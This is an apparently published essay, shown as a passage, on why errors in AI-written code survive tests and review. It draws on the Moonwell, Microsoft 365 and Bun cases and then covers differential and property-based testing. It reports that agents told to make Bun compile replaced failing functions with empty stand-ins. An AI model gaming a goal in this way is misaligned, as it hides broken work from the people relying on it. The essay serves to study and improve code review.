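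The models may have had good reason to approve some of these patches. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer that sees such a defect and decides that nobody asked for anything different is following its instructions. But this can't explain all the misses. Of the other 23 wrong patches, Opus at high effort accepted 8 (35%), and Haiku at low effort accepted 17 (74%). The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those, but six patches are too few to support much of a conclusion.

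Reading an AI reviewer's comments even when it approves a change seems sensible, but how much this helps depends on how often the models raised similar concerns about correct patches, which the study didn't measure. If they did so just as often, a concern would be little evidence that the patch was wrong.

Rejections were much more informative. The models rejected wrong patches 205 times and named the tested defect in 146 of those reviews. They rejected correct patches only 27 times, and in 18 of those they found a real defect that the official fix also contained. Nearly all rejections included a demonstration, such as an input and its wrong output, that a person can check in a minute or two.

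A second review by a similar model would have added little. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, including 22 that Opus also rejected. When Opus reviewed 20 patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on each one.

The patches also came from public issues that the models may have seen in training. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered and 31% for those it remembered only in part. Opus may have approved patches that looked like the fix it knew without checking them properly, or the well-remembered issues may have been harder to review. Either way, the rates could differ for a company's private code.

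The study has other limitations that count against treating 45% as a constant. All the patches came from one project, and language models did most of the judging of what each review had said. The first author develops a product that uses AI to review code, although that gives him little reason to exaggerate how much such reviewers miss. No people reviewed the same patches, so the study doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

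### Small programs with planted bugs

AI reviewers look far better in other experiments. Farrag had six models review short, self-contained Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. After checking the labels, he had 612 buggy programs and 424 that were supposedly correct. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy ones. One of the six was Haiku 5.5 at high effort, which accepted 51% of the wrong Django patches in a different experiment.

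In one case, Haiku reviewed a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)`, found that the function would then repeat that second call forever, and proposed a fix that worked. When the models were asked for a fix as well as a verdict, 93% of their fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

This task was easier because the whole program fitted on a screen and the requirement stated what it should do, so the models didn't need to know about code elsewhere. The bugs were also different, because Farrag kept a buggy program only if it failed its tests, whereas Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had passed theirs. Those tests had already screened out Django patches with more obvious errors. The refund change has also passed all 300 tests, so the 1% figure is very weak evidence of what an AI reviewer would miss there.

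The models were also better at finding subtle errors than the first results suggested. When asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag looked into the disputed programs and found that 79 of the 424 were defective, many because of details such as numbers too large for Java's ordinary integers. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to about 6%. A mistaken rejection can still do harm if someone applies the proposed fix without testing it, because about one in six fixes to programs labelled correct failed the tests or didn't run.

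Farrag also showed the models what each program returned for the examples in its requirement. This lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points and acceptance of buggy programs by only half a point.

### Does it help to see more of the program?

Reviewers can't find some errors, such as passing cents to `credit`, by reading only the edited lines, so AI reviewers might do better when they see more of the program.

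*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found the opposite. It took 350 changes that people had reviewed and counted how many of the reviewers' points eight AI models also raised. Given a short summary and the edited lines, the models raised between 15% and 31% of them. All eight did worse when they were also given code from the surrounding files, and worse again with information about the tests added. The drop was largest for problems that can be understood only by reading the unchanged code nearby, although the extra material should have helped most with those.

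Kumar suggests that the additional text drew the models' attention away from the edits. But the experiment tested only a small amount of context, which is very different from letting a reviewer search the whole program. The largest version was about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), only 500 more than the smallest, for changes that added 218 lines on average. The human comments are also an imperfect standard, since people raise matters of taste and miss real errors, so a model that raised different points may not have been a worse reviewer.

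Access to the whole project doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors either. The models that reviewed the Django patches could open any file in the project and still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) gave the reviewing model only the edits and a single turn to respond. None of 36 failing patches passed its tests after the author model had considered the review. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the access helped.

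Carefully chosen context may be more useful than a large amount of context. Kumar cites LAURA, a system that looks up relevant material for each review and improved the quality of AI reviews by up to 38% on one measure. For the refund change, a human or AI reviewer could start with the definition of every function the new code calls. That would put `credit` and its comment, "amount in whole dollars", next to the line that passes it cents.

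## Errors that pass both the tests and the spot-checks

Tests miss an error if none of their inputs triggers it, or if the expected result is wrong in the same way as the code. A spot-check misses it if the reviewer never reads the faulty code, or if each line they read is fine on its own. Reading all 40 functions of the refund change would leave no code unread, but the reviewer could still miss errors that don't show in any single line.

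These errors fall into roughly six kinds, grouped by why both checks miss them, and some errors belong to more than one kind. This section omits mistakes in the request itself, because they would remain even if the code did exactly what the request says.

### Parts that disagree about meaning

Moonwell is an automated lending service for cryptocurrencies. Borrowers deposit one currency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral becomes worth too little, anyone can pay back part of the loan and take some of the collateral in return. The program therefore needs a current price for every currency it accepts. One of these is cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. Its dollar price is the product of two numbers, which in February 2026 were roughly:

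cbETH in dollars = cbETH in ether × ether in dollars = 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

That month, Moonwell adopted a change that left out the multiplication. The program then valued a $2,200 token at $1.12 (Rekt, *Moonwell*, 2026).

Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000. At the right price, the loan was safe. At $1.12 it looked almost entirely unsecured, so a stranger could pay back about a dollar and take a token worth $2,200. The remaining $999 then had no collateral behind it, which makes it bad debt. Traders and their bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, before Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* gives the resulting bad debt. (An "oracle" here is a source of prices, not the oracle that judges a test.)

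The change had gone through tests, a review and a governance vote, in which holders of a service's tokens approve changes. A test that checks whether the price is positive and recent would accept 1.12, and so would a test written by someone who also believed the number was in dollars. A reviewer who checked only the line that fetches the number would find that it correctly fetches an exchange rate. As with the cents and dollars in the refund example, the mistake is in how the next piece of code interprets the number.

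One warning sign is a number that passes between pieces of code without its unit. A variable called `price` could hold dollars or ether, so a name like `cbeth_price_in_eth` is clearer. Another warning sign is a value that makes no sense to someone who knows the subject. cbETH is worth slightly more than ether, so anybody who knew this and saw it priced at $1.12 next to ether at nearly $2,000 would have known something was wrong.

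It is hard to determine how much of this was due to AI. Rekt notes that the change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) records the loss in a public list of AI incidents. But a co-author line shows only that the model worked on the change, not whether the model or a person left out the multiplication. A security auditor later said that a senior developer could have made the same mistake.

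Moonwell had made similar mistakes before. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, it mispriced a different asset in November 2025 and took on almost $3.7 million in bad debt. Rekt counts three such failures in a little over four months, with bad debt totaling about $7.8 million. This suggests that how Moonwell checked its prices mattered at least as much as who wrote this change.

Fang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect errors of this kind from agents. Models had more trouble with connected functions than with single ones, though the same may well be true of people.

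### Something absent

Suppose the agent never thought about refunds that the bank rejects, so it wrote no code to reverse their ledger entries. A reviewer then has no line to question, and there is probably no test for this case either, since the same oversight affects both the code and the tests.

Even when a missing check is a standard one, reviewers often overlook it, as most did in Braz and colleagues' first experiment.

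An agent can also lose something that was already in the code. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports on a talk by Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Levin discussed a patch in version 6.15 that a language model had written entirely, including its description, and that he had reviewed and tested himself. The patch replaced a hand-built hash table (a structure for finding stored items quickly) with the kernel's standard version.

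The model correctly converted the table's size, which was the trickier part. The old code gave the size as 128, but the standard version needs the exponent, which is 7 because 128 is 2^7. Passing 128 would have been an error of meaning like Moonwell's. The model also removed a later operation that was no longer necessary.

But the line that created the old table ended with `__read_mostly`, and its replacement doesn't have it. `__read_mostly` marks the table to be stored with other data that rarely changes, which can make reading it faster. The kernel has a version of the standard table that does the same, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, but the model didn't use it. A reader pointed this out in the comments under Corbet's article, after the patch was in the kernel.

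Any harm was slight. The table returns the same items with or without the word, so an ordinary test would pass. Another commenter thought removing it might even be an improvement under the kernel's newer guidelines. But the patch's description didn't mention the removal, so it seems nobody had decided on it.

Levin, who wrote the file that defines the standard hash table, said in the comments that he had overlooked the missing word too. The maintainer who accepted the patch, nevets, explained in *ReviewGPT* (2025) that he had thought Levin wrote the patch, and that Levin would not have casually removed the word without mentioning it.

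When reviewing a colleague's work, it is normally sensible to assume that a detail an expert doesn't mention probably doesn't matter. This inference fails if a model made the edit, because the expert may never have considered the detail. The maintainer said he would have looked more closely if he had known where the patch came from. He thought the missing word was a distraction from the real problem, which was that nobody had told him.

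In this case the diff contained a clue, because the removed line ends with a word that the new line lacks. Reviewers can look for such omissions by checking where each part of the removed lines went. Code that was never written is harder to notice. Often the clue is something without its usual counterpart, such as a ledger entry that no code can reverse or a request to the bank with no code to handle a refusal.

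It isn't clear that agents omit things more often than people do. One commenter on the Linux patch argued that reviewers look for the mistakes that well-meaning people typically make, while language models make different ones. Another agreed that a person could have made this mistake, but thought it less likely. In the larger studies, omissions were rare among the patches that Wang and colleagues examined but common among those that Yu and colleagues' tests rejected. Neither study has a comparable figure for patches written by people.

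### Properties nobody tested

Most tests check whether the program returns the right result. A program can do that and still be far too slow, or return the right result to someone who should not have it.

An AI-written rewrite of SQLite, a widely used database program, shows how large such a gap can be. The rewrite passed its tests, but it was 20,171 times slower than SQLite at looking up rows by their primary key, the column that identifies each row. This is one of the most common things a database does. In the payment service, such a lookup might be:

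```
SELECT * FROM payments WHERE id = 4711
```

The main cause was in the query planner, the part of a database that decides how to find the requested rows. SQLite gives each row an internal number and keeps the rows in a tree sorted by that number, so it can find any row in a few steps. If a programmer declares `id` as an integer primary key, SQLite treats `id` as another name for the internal number. The rewrite's planner recognised only the built-in names, such as `rowid`. When a query used `id`, the rewrite read the table row by row.

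A row-by-row scan and a search that halves the remaining rows at each step find the same row, so a test that compares results passes with either method. A speed test might also miss the difference if its table is small. With ten rows, the scan reads at most ten. With a million, it reads half a million on average, while the halving search takes about 20 steps. If a payment service looked up one payment in that larger table for each of 10,000 refunds a day, the scan would read about five billion rows a day, while the halving search would take about 200,000 steps.

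A spot-check could easily miss this as well, because the code that looks for `rowid` does so correctly. A reader has to know how SQLite treats primary keys to notice that the list of names is too short. But if doubling the number of rows doubles the time for one lookup, the program is probably reading the whole table. We can't tell from one rewrite how common such slowness is in AI-written code.

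Security is similar, because ordinary tests use ordinary requests. Suppose the agent added this function to handle refund requests from merchants:

```
def handle_request(user, payment_id, amount):
    payment = payments.get(payment_id)
    refund(payment.merchant, payment.customer, amount)
```

The refund function never checks who is making the request, so anyone with an account could refund anyone else's payments. The tests would still pass if they all logged in as the merchant who received the payment. The function needs a line such as `if user != payment.merchant: raise PermissionError`. A reviewer could spot the error by noticing that the function receives `user` but never uses it.

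SusVibes, a benchmark from December 2025, measured how often coding agents write insecure changes. Its 200 tasks are feature requests from open-source projects that programmers had implemented with code later found to be vulnerable. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks but working and secure code for only 10.5% of them, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

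This is strong evidence that passing functional tests is a poor indicator of security on tasks like these. It isn't evidence that agents write less secure code than people, because the researchers chose tasks that people had got wrong. The rate for ordinary tasks is probably much lower, and Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model.

Human reviewers don't reliably catch errors that tests miss. In Braz and colleagues' later experiment, hardly anyone who wasn't told to look for security problems noticed the password in the log file.

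### Failures that need load, timing or a rare state

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service stopped working for most of its customers, and it took about a day to recover. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's preliminary explanation. In July, Microsoft had updated its gateway servers, which pass customers' connections on to email and other services. The update passed load tests, which check how a program performs under heavy use, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without problems.

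The update contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same lock. The contention was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the test traffic also differed from real traffic.

Testing on fewer cores can hide such a defect completely. In a simple model with invented numbers, each request keeps one core busy and needs a shared lock for 2% of that time. With 16 busy cores, the lock is in use 32% of the time and waits stay short, however long the test runs. With 64 busy cores, the requests would need the lock 128% of the time, which is impossible. If requests keep arriving as fast as 64 cores could otherwise handle them, the queue grows until the server runs out of memory.

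The defect also needed unusual production conditions to cause harm. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, lists three: reduced server capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the email gateways, and peak traffic in North America. According to the report, this combination was within the normal operating range and would have been harmless without the defect. The two versions of the report differ on why capacity was low. The preliminary version attributes it to an unrelated fault the day before, which took out nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity, while the final version mentions planned maintenance.

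When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to the others. This is normally a good safety measure, but here it spread the failure. If a service divides its traffic evenly, losing 14% of its servers increases the load on each remaining one by 16%, because 1/0.86 is about 1.16. Losing half doubles the load, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive. The usual tools for undoing a change didn't work quickly because the change was months old.

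A long period without failures is evidence that an update is safe only under the conditions that occurred during that period. Suppose a failure needs two independent conditions, each of which occurs on 5% of days. Both occur on about one day in 400, so the faulty update has a 78% chance of running for 100 days without failing.

Reading the code may not help much either, because the edited lines leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know to tell whether a lock will cause trouble. That depends on how many processes use the lock, how long each one holds it and how many run at once. Locks often make code safer, and the refund change needs one to handle simultaneous refunds on the same payment, so a reviewer might count it in the change's favour. A reviewer can look for anything that many requests share, such as a lock, a queue or a common total, and ask what happens when all those requests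 need it at the same time.

This kind of failure is not unique to AI. Errors that depend on timing are much older than AI-written code, and Owicki and Gries were already studying them in 1976. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* also quotes Microsoft's statement that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". But Microsoft said this on November 13, when it was still blaming a network upgrade and had not yet named the July update, so the statement is weaker evidence about who wrote the faulty code than it may seem.

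### Changes that are each right but clash when combined

Suppose the card company keeps a fee of 2 on every payment of 100, and a customer who gets a full refund should receive 98. The refund agent's change subtracts the fee when the service pays out a refund. Meanwhile, another agent working on the accounts makes a change that subtracts the fee when the service records the payment. The customer gets 98 with either change alone, but 96 with both.

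The two agents edited different files, so the version control system combines their edits without warning. It compares lines of text and reports a conflict only when two changes edit the same lines or nearby ones. Each change passed its tests because the tests ran before the other change was added.

Rerunning all the tests after merging helps only if one of them records a payment and then refunds it. A refund test that starts from a ready-made payment with 100 remaining will still get 98, and a test of the accounts will still find that the service recorded 98. A reviewer could read all of either change, fully understand the program as it stood that morning, and find nothing wrong.

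The Microsoft outage was partly of this kind. Moving Teams traffic to another gateway about 15 hours before the outage was a routine step, according to Office Watch. The July update had also been running without trouble, but it was defective from the start, so this was not a clash between two correct changes.

The number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of changes. Five simultaneous changes form 10 pairs that could clash, while 50 form 1,225. Agents make it easy to have many changes in progress, and when two agents start from the same version of a program, neither has information about the other's work unless somebody provides it. This is a good reason to expect more clashes, but the actual increase would have to be measured. Most pairs of changes are unrelated, and a team could keep the number of open changes low by merging them quickly.

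Two open changes that involve the same business fact, such as the card fee, deserve a closer look even if they share no files. So does a change based on an old version of the program.

### Gradual loss of structure

Some changes do no harm when merged. For example, if the refund agent copies half of the chargeback code, the program may work perfectly. The next agent then copies the same rule for a different purpose. Neither change causes a failure, but together they make the program harder to change correctly.

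Suppose the rule for which payments are refundable is written in five places in the code, and the law changes. If a programmer updates one copy and has a 90% chance of finding each of the others, they will find all four only 66% of the time. If they miss any, a reviewer will see four or fewer correct edits and no sign of the outdated copy, so the omission can go unnoticed until it causes damage.

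Tests can't detect the problem earlier because the code still behaves correctly, and spot-checks can't because each copy of the rule is correct. The compiler that Naur described also lost its structure gradually, and all its programmers were human. A reviewer can notice a new function that closely resembles an old one, or a small correction that needs the same edit in several files.

There is more evidence of AI involvement in this kind of error than in most of the others, but it is indirect. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written patches, mainly for poor code quality. However, METR examined single patches and did not follow projects over time, so it didn't measure whether they lost structure.

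A related worry is that fewer people will understand the code. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a discussion among Linux developers, several of whom expected more patches with subtle bugs from people who don't understand what they are submitting. David Hildenbrand worried that such contributors would pass his questions on to the tool that had written the patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman said the number of low-quality patches was already rising.

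This was the developers' experience in August 2025, and they didn't all agree. Kees Cook opposed a ban and thought the tools were becoming interesting. Al Viro called them "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they didn't understand, so the problem is older than language models. Steve Rostedt suggested that recording which tool wrote a patch could help developers find patterns in the bugs it introduces. Keeping such records for human-written patches too would help show whether agents make any of these errors more often than people do.

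| Kind of error | Why tests miss it | Why spot-checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that disagree about meaning | The expected results rest on the same misunderstanding, or each test covers only one part | Each part is correct under its own reading of the value |
| Something absent | Nobody thought of the case, so nobody wrote a test for it | There is no faulty line to read, and at most a removed one |
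| Untested properties, such as speed and security | The results are right for ordinary requests and small amounts of data | The code does what it appears to do, and the problem depends on data size or on who is asking |
| Failures that need load, timing or a rare state | The conditions don't occur during the tests | The edited lines don't show how many processes will run at once or on what machines |
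| Changes that clash when combined | Each change's tests ran without the other change, and later runs may not cover both | Each change is correct for the version of the program that its reviewer saw |
| Gradual loss of structure | The program still behaves correctly | Each copy or addition is acceptable by itself |

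## Adding checks that reach the remaining errors

Most of the errors that survive tests and spot-checks can be found by running enough of the program at once, provided someone can recognise a wrong result. A reviewer who doesn't know how the parts work together can still do this, but needs another way to judge the results, such as comparing them with a second program's output or checking them against a rule that every correct result obeys.

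### Comparing the results with another program's

Suppose the company rewrites its whole payment service in a faster language and wants it to behave exactly as before. The old service can then act as the oracle for the new one. A script sends both the same requests and compares what comes back:

```
for request in requests:
    assert new_service(request) == old_service(request)
```

Testers call this differential testing. Nobody has to work out the right answer to any request, so the script can run millions of them. It also doesn't matter which function a mistake is in. If the new `debit` takes cents and the new `credit` takes dollars, the first refund will produce different balances.

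A clean run proves that the two services agree on those requests. If the script used 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, the company can be 95% confident that the services disagree on at most about 0.1% of real requests. Ordinary random tests give the same limit, but they require someone to supply 3,000 expected results.

The company has to keep the old service running and make sure neither copy charges real cards during the test. Somebody also has to look at the differences, because some, such as a different timestamp, are harmless. The comparison misses any mistake both services make and anything the script doesn't compare, such as response times.

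### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest public example of this approach is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Until May 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Bun kept having bugs in which it used memory after releasing it, released it twice, or never released it. Rust prevents many of these mistakes by refusing to compile the code or by releasing memory automatically.

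*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the team's own account, written by Bun's creator. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did the work with an unreleased Claude model, so he has reasons to present it favourably. But he also describes quite a lot that went wrong.

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept its structure and behaviour. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to exist. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 agents at a time translated the rest. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then got individual commands to run before starting on the tests.

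For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate conversations, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to look for errors in the code. In one case, the new code passed a pipe (a channel between two programs) to a library that finishes closing it a moment later. Rust freed the pipe's memory as soon as that part of the code ended, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer caught the error using knowledge of the library's behavior that wasn't in the edited lines.

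When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Two days after the agents first ran the tests on the team's servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. On May 14, eleven days after the work began, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were really running. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's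 public prices, and he estimates it would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

Sumner read much of the new code, though not all of it, beside the Zig version, and he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. He had also written the first version of Bun, and the translation kept its structure. That gave him a far better understanding of the code as a whole than the refund reviewer has, so the port is weaker evidence than its size suggests for merging code that nobody understands.

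The decision was also quick. On May 5, according to heise's *AI Porting*, Sumner wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". Nine days later, the code was Bun's main version.

The first large user was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17. Sumner writes that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the newest public release was 1.3.14. Claude Code's use of the Rust version is good evidence that the parts of Bun it relies on work, but other programs rely on other parts. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed dates for the stable public release, starting with July 7. According to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), that release came out on August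 20.

### What the million assertions missed

By July 8 the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four:

- A Zig check became a Rust `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the version that users get. The check also added a file to a list, so that step disappeared with it, and live reloading broke for some React projects.
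- When a certain kind of text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one. The Rust code crashed.
- An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.
- Bun began to process colour markers after inserting package names into a message instead of before, and the package `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr`.

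Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, which makes them hard to find by reading the versions side by side. Running both versions on the same fresh inputs and comparing the results would probably have found some of them. The million assertions record what developers expected Bun to do in cases they had thought of, and the Zig version met those expectations, but fresh inputs could have tested other cases. About half of a set of random-length texts would have had an odd number of bytes, so the crash would have appeared almost immediately. Finding the filename limit would have required a far bigger test.

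The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the new program with the old one treats the old one as correct, so it can't catch a mistake like this while both behave the same way. A difference between them isn't always a fault, either. One test required Bun to stop with an error on a file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed.

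More regressions turned up after the stable release. The September 4 notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) list 15 of the fixed bugs as regressions in version 1.4.0. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. The notes don't separate errors in the port from errors in the many new features of version 1.4, so the total for the port is unknown. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that people can still reproduce in the last Zig version.

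Another error produced no wrong results in the tests. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a report, made within days of the merge, that the function `PathString::init` kept a reference to text without tracking how long the text would exist. Even code that followed all of Rust's safety rules could then read the text's memory after Bun had released it. Released memory often still holds its old contents for a while, so a program with this fault can pass its tests and fail much later.

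The report relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for such violations. Bun's team now uses Miri on a growing part of the code, but a clean result doesn't rule out further errors of this kind because, according to Rust's documentation, Miri only detects problems in the runs it checks.

### When no other program does the same job

The refund change adds something the old service couldn't do, so there is nothing to compare refunds with directly. But the company can still check everything the change was supposed to leave alone by replaying last month's payments through both versions. If a charge or an account balance differs, the change has broken something.

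Sometimes another organisation has already written suitable tests. Bun has to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, so Bun's team also runs Node's tests. jarred and colleagues report that 3,743 of Node's test files passed in version 1.4.0, up from 1,450 in version 1.2.0. The team then ported a second program, a checker for TypeScript code. According to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), it passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests. For refunds, the card company may provide test cases that include rejected refunds.

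The company could also have somebody write a second, much simpler version from the request. This version might keep every payment and refund in one list and add up the whole list each time. It would be too slow for customers to use but short enough to read in full. However, it may contain the same misreading of the request as the first version, as happened with the separately written missile programs.

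Another substitute is a large collection of real inputs with expected results. *Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks computer commands into their parts. Its developer rarely reads the AI-written code, but has collected thousands of commands from real use and recorded how the program should interpret them. Every change has to pass the entire collection, which takes less than a minute to run, and commands that later cause trouble are added to it. The program also refuses to analyse commands that are too complex, so it has fewer cases to get right.

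This seems a sensible way to work, but another program uses these results to decide which commands an AI assistant may run without asking, so an attacker has a reason to write a command unlike any in the collection. The developer doesn't recommend the approach for most software, and thinks people should read most AI-written code. A program that handles customers' data and connects to outside systems, like the payment service, is much harder to check with so little effort.

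### Property-based testing

Tests can check a program's output against a general rule instead of a reference program. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to find one that breaks it. John Hughes and Koen Claessen popularized the method around 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library.

For refunds, one rule is that the total of all balances stays the same. With Hypothesis, a similar library for Python, the test could be:

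```
@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=10_000))
def test_total_is_unchanged(amount):
    merchant, customer = Account(10_000), Account(0)    # cents
    before = merchant.balance + customer.balance
    refund(merchant, customer, amount)
    assert merchant.balance + customer.balance == before
```

Suppose the library first tries an amount of 3,000. `debit` takes 3,000 cents from the merchant, leaving 7,000. `credit` treats the same number as dollars and gives the customer 300,000 cents. The total has gone from 10,000 to 307,000, so the test fails. The library then looks for a simpler failure and finds a refund of 1 cent, which leaves the merchant with 9,999 and the customer with 100, raising the total by 99. Anyone who sees a customer receive 100 cents for a 1-cent refund will probably guess that the code confused cents with dollars.

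The reviewer doesn't need to know that `credit` exists, but the test has to run the real `credit`. Testers often replace parts of a program with simple stand-ins to make tests faster, and a stand-in that takes cents would hide the error.

The same test also exposes the error in the attempted fix, `amount // 100`, which drops any odd cents. The test fails for all 9,900 of the 10,000 possible amounts that are not whole dollars. A person writing examples by hand could easily choose only whole-dollar amounts and miss the error.

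Errors that occur at a single value are harder to find with randomly generated inputs. If `can_refund` wrongly refuses full refunds and the library tries 100 random amounts out of 10,000, it has about a 1% chance of trying the full amount. Libraries like Hypothesis try extreme values more often than uniform random sampling would, and a tester can set the generator to choose the full amount half the time.

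Some very bad refund functions could also pass this test. The total stays the same if `refund` does nothing, or if it pays the wrong customer. A second rule could require the right customer's balance to rise by the amount of the refund, and a third could require `refund` to give an error to anyone except the merchant who received the payment. Writing these rules takes some thought, but far less than understanding 40 functions.

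The generator can also produce sequences of events. A sequence such as "pay 100, refund 60, refund 60" would catch a program that checks each refund only against the original payment. If the possible events include "the bank rejects the refund", the check that the ledger matches the bank's records will fail when nobody has written the code to reverse the entry. This is one of the few ways to find missing code by testing. Somebody has to think of the event, but not of the exact sequence that causes trouble. If the events run one after another, the test will still miss errors that happen only when two refunds overlap.

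The least demanding rule is that the program shouldn't crash, because checking it requires almost no knowledge of the program. Fuzzing tests this rule with huge numbers of generated inputs. After the port, Bun's team set up fuzzers that run all day on the code that reads JavaScript, CSS and other formats. Sumner reports 100 billion runs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Neither the million assertions nor the AI reviewers had caught those errors.

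### Limits, benchmarks and load tests

Tests happen before release, but a program can also check itself while it is in use. An end-to-end limit is a check at the point where the program affects the outside world, whatever the code before it has done. For refunds, that point is the request to the bank:

```
def send_to_bank(payment, payout):    # payout in cents
    if payment.paid_out + payout > payment.amount:
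        raise LimitExceeded
    ...
```

This check stops the program from paying out $3,000 on a $30 payment. It logically guarantees a limit on the size of the loss, as long as all payouts go through this function, `paid_out` is accurate, and a lock prevents two payouts on the same payment at once. It doesn't catch incorrect refunds within the limit, such as paying 96 to a customer who should get 98.

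A limit can also apply to a value the program receives. A rule to stop lending whenever the price of cbETH fell below that of ether would have blocked Moonwell's mistake. Such limits are easy to write, but they sometimes block legitimate business, so someone has to be available to handle exceptions.

Slow code and memory leaks call for benchmarks, which measure a program's time or memory use. The measurement should cover a range of sizes, because a single small run can hide the problem, as it could with the SQLite rewrite. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 MB each time it bundled a 60-module project, which few people would notice after one run. Sumner did it 2,000 times in both versions:

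| Times bundled | Memory, last Zig version | Memory, Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 1,500 | 5,097 MB | 608 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The Zig version's memory use grows in a nearly straight line, while the Rust version's levels off. A reviewer can see the leak in these figures without knowing where it is.

Load tests are for failures that occur only with many users or in an unusual state. To catch a defect like the one behind Microsoft's outage, testers need machines with as many processor cores as the production servers. They should also use realistic traffic and switch off some servers during the test. This is expensive, and nobody can try every combination of conditions.

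Some problems will therefore appear first in real use, and those are worth turning into tests. Prisma, which hosts applications that run on Bun, found memory leaks under real load and found that the program's database connection pool didn't recover after the company paused and resumed a virtual machine. Prisma later recreated the conditions for those failures with the Rust version, which handled them without trouble. That was a reasonable basis for switching, although it covers only the failures Prisma already knew about.

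End-to-end tests of the merged program before release can catch changes that clash when combined. For example, a test can record a payment and then refund it.

| Kind of error | Check that can reach it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that disagree about meaning | Comparison with another program, or a general rule tested on the real parts together | A misunderstanding that the reference or the rule shares |
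| Something absent | Generated sequences that include refusals and failures | Events that nobody thought to include |
| Untested speed or security | Benchmarks at growing sizes, and generated requests from the wrong users | Properties that nobody thought to measure |
| Failures that need load, timing or a rare state | Load tests on realistic machines, with limits to reduce the damage | Combinations of conditions that the test didn't create |
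| Changes that clash when combined | End-to-end tests of the merged program | Clashes in parts that those tests don't run |
| Gradual loss of structure | None of these | All of it, because the program still behaves correctly |

### Machine-checked proof

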